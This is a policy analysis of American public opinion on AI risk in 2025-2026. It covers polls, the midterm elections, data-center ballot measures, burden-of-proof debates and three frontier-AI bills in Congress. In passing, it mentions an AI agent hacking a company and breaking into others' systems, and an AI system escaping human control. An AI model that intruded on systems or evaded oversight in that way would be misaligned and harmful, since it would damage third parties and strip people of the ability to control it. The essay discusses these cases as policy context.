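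Polls that offer a simple choice between caution and speed get about the same answer each time. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. After the September news, Quinnipiac found 81% for safety over innovation. The questions differed, so the two polls can't show that opinion stayed the same, but the Fox News poll does show that a headline such as "eight in ten want caution" could have been written months before Coxon resigned.

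### Why a rise after coverage doesn't prove that coverage caused it

Even if concern did rise in September, several other things that affect opinion were changing during the same year, and a national poll can't separate their effects.

People's own experience with AI may also have affected opinion. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Familiarity might have made people more positive. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to harm society, compared with 47% of all Americans, though people who dislike AI are also less likely to try it. Concern about extinction, however, was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among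 Americans overall (36%) in YouGov's late 2024 poll.

Worry about jobs is another possible cause. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup found the largest rise in pessimism among adults under 30, where the share expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75% in a year. That age pattern fits worry about careers better than worry about extinction. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change in answers to a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026, with 63% expecting fewer jobs.

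A single poll answer can also reflect both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press he was mainly concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *The Terminator*. If a poll's only question is whether AI is moving too fast, it would record one answer for both.

Political scientists say people follow elite cues when they take their view of an issue from politicians or other prominent figures they trust. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were very concerned. The questions differ, but the gap suggests the parties were moving apart before September.

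Trump's opposition to slowing AI may have weakened Republicans' concern about its pace afterwards. In YouGov's May poll, 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 54% in AP-NORC's September poll, while the share of Democrats was almost the same in both (77% and 76%). This pattern fits Republicans following the president, but differences between the two pollsters could also explain it. His influence has limits, since 44% of Trump voters in the Politico poll still wanted to pause development.

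The executives who called for a slowdown also gave cues, but 74% of respondents in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Their warnings could still persuade people if a warning about one's own product seems more believable than praise for it.

Real incidents also make the effect of framing hard to isolate. If an AI agent hacks a company and concern rises, people may be reacting sensibly to the hack, and any accurate report might have had the same effect. Researchers would need to compare audiences who learned of the same incident from differently framed reports. The network newscasts offer a possible comparison because, according to Bonilla, two led with fears of an apocalypse and CBS was calmer. But people choose which network to watch, so the audiences may already have held different views on AI.

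Better evidence could come from re-interviewing the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked Americans the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. A third round after September would show who had changed their minds, and whether those who followed the news changed more than those who didn't.

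Researchers could also use the timing of a surprise, such as Coxon's resignation on 8 September. If a poll had been running from 5 to 11 September, they could have compared people interviewed before the resignation with people interviewed after it. Job fears and personal use of AI hardly change within a week, so they would be unlikely to explain a sudden difference. But people who answer a survey on its first day differ from those who answer on its last, and the comparison would capture only the immediate reaction.

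### Did worry about extinction push out other worries?

If extinction stories draw attention away from present harms, concern about present harms should have fallen as concern about extinction rose. If the two worries reinforce each other, both should have risen. None of these polls can clearly test this, because none asked about both in the same words before and after September.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,177 citizens about the effects of technology in general. Misinformation concerned 84% of them, privacy 83%, effects on children 79%, surveillance 76% and the end of humanity 41%. The last figure is not comparable with the 73% concerned about human survival in Quinnipiac's September poll, because Quinnipiac asked specifically about future AI.

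After the news, people still ranked familiar dangers at least as high as speculative ones. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This question separates dangers by who causes them rather than by when they happen, so someone who chose the first answer may have been thinking of fraud today or of a terrorist with a biological weapon in 2030. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly equal shares wanted the government to prioritize human control and to prioritize protecting workers, but respondents could rate every goal as very important, so their answers reveal little about which goal they would put first.

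The repeated questions provide little evidence of crowding out. Expectations of harm in daily life stayed about level between March and September, when a large crowding-out effect should have lowered them. They didn't rise either, which counts slightly against the idea that one worry increases another. The clearest case of worries growing together came earlier, between March and June 2025, when YouGov found that concern about the end of the human race increased and the share of people very concerned about particular effects of AI rose slightly. But fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry over the same months.

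Neither pattern shows much about how people rank AI against other issues. Jain found in the summer of 2026 that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. That means more than nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely put two other issues first. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life. In answer to Gallup's open question that autumn, 1% named advancing technology, which suggests that September didn't change this much. For most people, concern about extinction seems to compete more with the cost of living and other issues they want the government to deal with than with concern about biased software or lost jobs.

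## How public support becomes policy, and how it fails to

Large majorities of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring them to. Part of the reason is that very few voters in the November 3 midterm elections chose a candidate because of AI, so lawmakers who ignored the majority risked little. When voters could decide a question about AI directly, in local ballot measures on data centers, they almost always voted for restrictions.

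The public agrees more about whether to regulate AI than about how. Politicians and experts disagree about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it restricts a technology, and people who call a danger "speculative" can favor very different policies.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI came last, at 1%, among the issues that drove people's votes in post-election polling that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described at a Newsweek event (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

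In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This is compatible with the earlier finding it seems to contradict, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as decisive. Someone who opposes a data center may also be thinking of electricity bills rather than anything an AI system might do.

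In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, while 93% chose inflation. A similarly small share of voters named AI as a top issue in Jain's summer poll.

A large majority can have little influence on policy when few of its members vote on the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 want independent testing of AI models but only 1,000 will choose a candidate on that basis. A representative who blocks a testing bill risks at most those 1,000 votes, and only if the opponent promises something better. If an industry group then offers to pay for advertising against anyone who supports the bill, voting for it may look riskier than voting against it.

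Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide one subject at a time and don't have to rank data centers above the price of groceries. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments.

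These places were not a random sample, because such measures usually reach the ballot where there is already a dispute. Still, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek event, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

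It is less clear how much these votes were about AI. People complained about electricity, water and the environment, but some of Buchanan's focus group members also wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry that the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A data center may be the only part of the AI industry that local voters can reject. If so, the ballot measures were partly votes for precaution, but this is an impression from people who work in politics, and none of them cited a poll that separates worries about AI from the local complaints.

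### Parties, leaders and money

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle that issue. Owning an issue gives a party a reason to keep talking about it. Neither party owned AI in the fall of 2026, when Americans told AP-NORC they had little confidence in either to manage it.

Democrats came closest on data centers. CBS found that most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democratic candidates. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

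Agreement between the parties didn't produce a law either. In mid-September, a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of these proposals had a timetable for a vote. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and an issue the parties agree on gives them little to campaign on.

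The September news coincided with more legislative activity. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that politicians' vague statements turned into detailed bills within a few months. Alarming coverage may therefore have affected what lawmakers wrote before it affected how anybody voted, but lawmakers were also reacting to real incidents.

Opponents of strict regulation are better organized than its supporters in the general public. A handful of companies would pay for mandatory testing, while its benefits would be spread across everyone, so the companies have a much stronger reason to lobby. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced support. Mills reports that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both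 parties in the midterms. This doesn't prove that the spending stopped any particular bill, because AI is so low among voters' priorities that many bills might have stalled anyway.

### What kinds of rules people choose

Distrust of government could be another obstacle, since people may want AI restrained but doubt that officials can do it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Trust in governments as part of the AI system averaged 3.1 on a 7-point scale and trust in companies averaged 3.4, but respondents tended to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively (4.8).

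Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, holding the other attitudes and demographics constant. The table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude.

| Attitude | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
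| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear relationship |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Trust in government also predicted greater support, but only after the adjustments. Without them, it had almost no relationship with support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.05) or for bans (−0.01). People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those attitudes go with less support for restrictions. So distrust of government is probably not a major reason people would oppose AI rules, although it could make them doubt that a law would work and so care less about getting one passed.

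The study is correlational, and people who already want a ban may rate the risks higher for that reason. Its measure of risk averaged questions about extinction, personal harm, harm to Americans and harm to future generations. Answers to the four were closely related (a reliability score of 0.88 out of 1), so people who fear one of these dangers tend to fear the others, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a single coalition.

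German data suggest that people disagree more about how strict AI rules should be than about whether to have them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among those who thought the planned EU rules weren't strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate and 73% among those who thought them too strict.

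People who feared losing control of AI tended to want stricter rules. Among those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But this fear explained less than 1% of the variation in support for having legal requirements at all, probably because almost everyone already supported them. Polling people only on whether AI needs rules may therefore miss most of the effect of alarming news.

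People who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media were also more likely to want legal requirements (92%, compared with 82% of others). Media use could have raised their support, or people who care about politics may both follow the news and favor regulation. Only about 23% had already heard of the EU rules, so many respondents were judging a law they knew little about.

The seven-country conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to the choices legislators face. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of proposals that could differ in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

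People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of the pairs, and in those pairs the safety proposals necessarily won half the time. Among the pairs with different goals, the share choosing safety was:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.605

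About 60% chose safety and 40% innovation. That majority is clear but smaller than the 81% to 14% in Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked about the goal on its own. The results aren't directly comparable, because Lundgren and Tallberg pooled seven countries and kept inattentive respondents, whose random answers pull the result towards 50%.

Preferences about who should write the rules were only about a quarter as strong. Americans favored government over technology firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across the seven countries, respondents preferred governments to firms for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between them for AI in the workplace. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put safety first less strongly than others did. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group, so they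 may underestimate how cautious their voters are.

The proposals didn't mention extinction, costs or delays, so the study can't show how much people would give up for safety. Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices, which fits the evidence that neither party owns the issue.

### Who has to prove the danger?

Even a government that wants to follow public opinion must decide whether to act on an unproven danger. The dispute is largely about which mistake would be worse. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price draws on Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and criminal courts. Emergency room doctors examine many healthy people to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting someone innocent. In each case, the burden of proof falls on the conclusion that would do more harm if it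 were wrong.

Price compares extinction risk to cases in an emergency room. Eight billion lives are at stake if people wrongly dismiss the danger, so Price argues that dismissing it, as *Nature*'s editors did, requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers' warnings about cold seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

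The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite starting point, "permissionless innovation". On this view, people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that a particular one will do serious harm, and society should fix problems as they appear. The burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial. Supporters argue that people can imagine a disaster for any invention, while nobody sees the cures and products that an unnecessary rule prevents. They also argue that regulators learn which dangers are real mainly by watching a technology in use.

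The best reply to supporters of permissionless innovation is that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. An employer can withdraw a faulty hiring program and compensate its victims, but nobody could correct an extinction. Supporters can object that this is "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify giving up almost anything. If the imagined disaster is big enough, they can say, precaution would forbid every new technology.

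Price accepts this point as reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny. Critics can respond that those estimates are judgments not backed by statistics, and that leading scientists disagree. Price answers that risk managers often have only rough expert judgments to work with, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

This is a good argument for taking extinction risk seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular restriction is a good idea. A simple calculation separates the two questions. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, r the share of that probability the precaution would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the precaution in the same units. The precaution is worth taking if:

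p × r × L > C

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, and the delay causes a million deaths because new medicines arrive later. The precaution is then worth taking if p, the probability of the catastrophe, is above 1,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8,000,000,000), which is 0.00125, or 1 in 800.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. Someone can accept that extinction would be terrible and still oppose a pause because C is high, or because r is close to zero if developers in other countries carry on. Someone who favors independent testing can reply that a few weeks of tests cost far less than a long pause.

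News stories that present an AI danger as "not yet" here also raise the question of when to act. If the danger is decades away, governments might do better to wait until they understand which precautions would work. Price responds by citing Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions made about technology now can heavily constrain later options. Waiting is therefore safest when a precaution will still be possible afterwards. Governments can write testing rules later, though perhaps not in time, but they may be unable to recall a powerful AI system that has escaped human control.

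### Three political uses of "speculative"

Critics of extinction warnings use the word "speculative" to argue that governments should deal with present harms first. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk", and *Nature*'s editors contrasted such fears with "actual risks". These critics usually want more AI regulation, but aimed at bias, surveillance and fraud rather than hypothetical superintelligence. There is only weak evidence for their fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms.

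For people who want little regulation, the same word is a reason to wait, because permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts harm. Opponents can also turn this standard against critics who want present harms regulated. A government that waits for proof before acting on extinction could also wait before protecting workers, since mass job loss is still largely a forecast. Even once layoffs happen, Mamo acknowledged at the Newsweek event, it can be difficult to tell when automation was the cause.

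Others say companies issue speculative warnings because such warnings serve their interests. *Nature*'s editorial compared the focus on doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand" that weakens the case for regulation. The opposite accusation is that warnings lead to strict rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control.

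We would expect companies to resist binding laws if they use alarm to avoid regulation, and to welcome expensive licenses if they use it to shut out competitors. Brockman's position shows how hard it is to tell a company's motive from the outside. He backs Leading the Future, but Hashim and colleagues report that he and Sam Altman also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, suspects that industry leaders want rules that don't constrain them much. But a person can sincerely support some standards and oppose others.

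The motives of people who warn about AI matter to the public, since 26% of Americans in the September Politico poll thought warnings of extinction were marketing. Motives matter less to whether the danger is real. Price argues that attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm are mostly noise, unless they bear on how credible the advice is. Motives do affect credibility when a company is the only source, which is a reason for governments to rely on independent tests rather than on companies' warnings or reassurances.

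### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of these models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
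| Lead sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Party support | One Republican | Democrats only | Democrats only |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Conditions for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval first | No binding federal safety standards |
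| Limits on the pace of AI | Regulators could set them | No direct limits | No direct limits |

The MONITOR Act is the most precautionary about release because developers need permission, which puts the burden of proof on them. The FRONTIER Act is closer to permissionless innovation because it sets no binding safety standards, although the government could still step in. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest overall. It would let regulators limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require humans to keep overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow regulators to ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

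When Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors, it aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its requirements varied with developer size, which partly answers the worry that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors. Trahan's revision instead leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally backed it, though the two are still talking.

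None of the three is likely to become law soon. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump, who opposed slowing AI in September, could veto a bill. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work.

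The White House has taken precautionary steps without Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as effectively turning the administration's current approach into law. The SI Force, a White House body, has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Policy can therefore move towards precaution even when the issue wins few votes and the president plays down the danger. But a later administration can drop such requirements more easily than repeal a law.

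### Can one law address present and future dangers?

The three bills mostly target catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They don't directly address job losses, biased hiring software or children's use of chatbots, which are closer to what most voters worry about. Some of their provisions could also help with these problems.

| Measure | Present harms | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
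| Testing before release | Helps if testers also look for bias, fraud or harm to children | Helps if testers look for loss of control |
| Legal liability | Gives victims a way to recover their losses | Deters careless companies, but nobody could collect after an extinction |
| Limits on the pace of AI | Give workers and schools time to adapt | Give researchers time to find safeguards |
| Keeping state laws | Protects state rules on deepfakes and other current problems | Lets states go further than Congress |

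Liability is the clearest example of why a single tool may not be enough. It makes companies pay after something goes wrong, so it suits harms that victims can survive and trace to a company. Persily told the Newsweek audience that existing liability law could address some specific harms but not existential risk, and suggested adding testing before release and incident reports. Incident reports may be the easiest measure to agree on. If a company has to report when its AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the victims learn about the harm and researchers learn something about how control of AI could fail.

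Groups with different priorities have already supported the same demands. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter put catastrophic risk first and listed child safety rules for chatbots among "other important measures". Consumer and family groups accepted that order, but signing a letter commits them to little, and they might object if Congress passed only the rules on advanced models.

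Jobs are the hardest part of a law that would address both job losses and extinction. Warnings about job losses moved people more than warnings of extinction in both message tests. Yet Mamo, who heard young union members in Michigan talk about their fears for their careers, admitted that policymakers don't have a strong set of answers for them. There are detailed bills on extinction, but few voters would choose a candidate because of them. A law that combined independent testing with help for workers could bring the two groups of voters together, though lawmakers would have to write the part about jobs almost from scratch.
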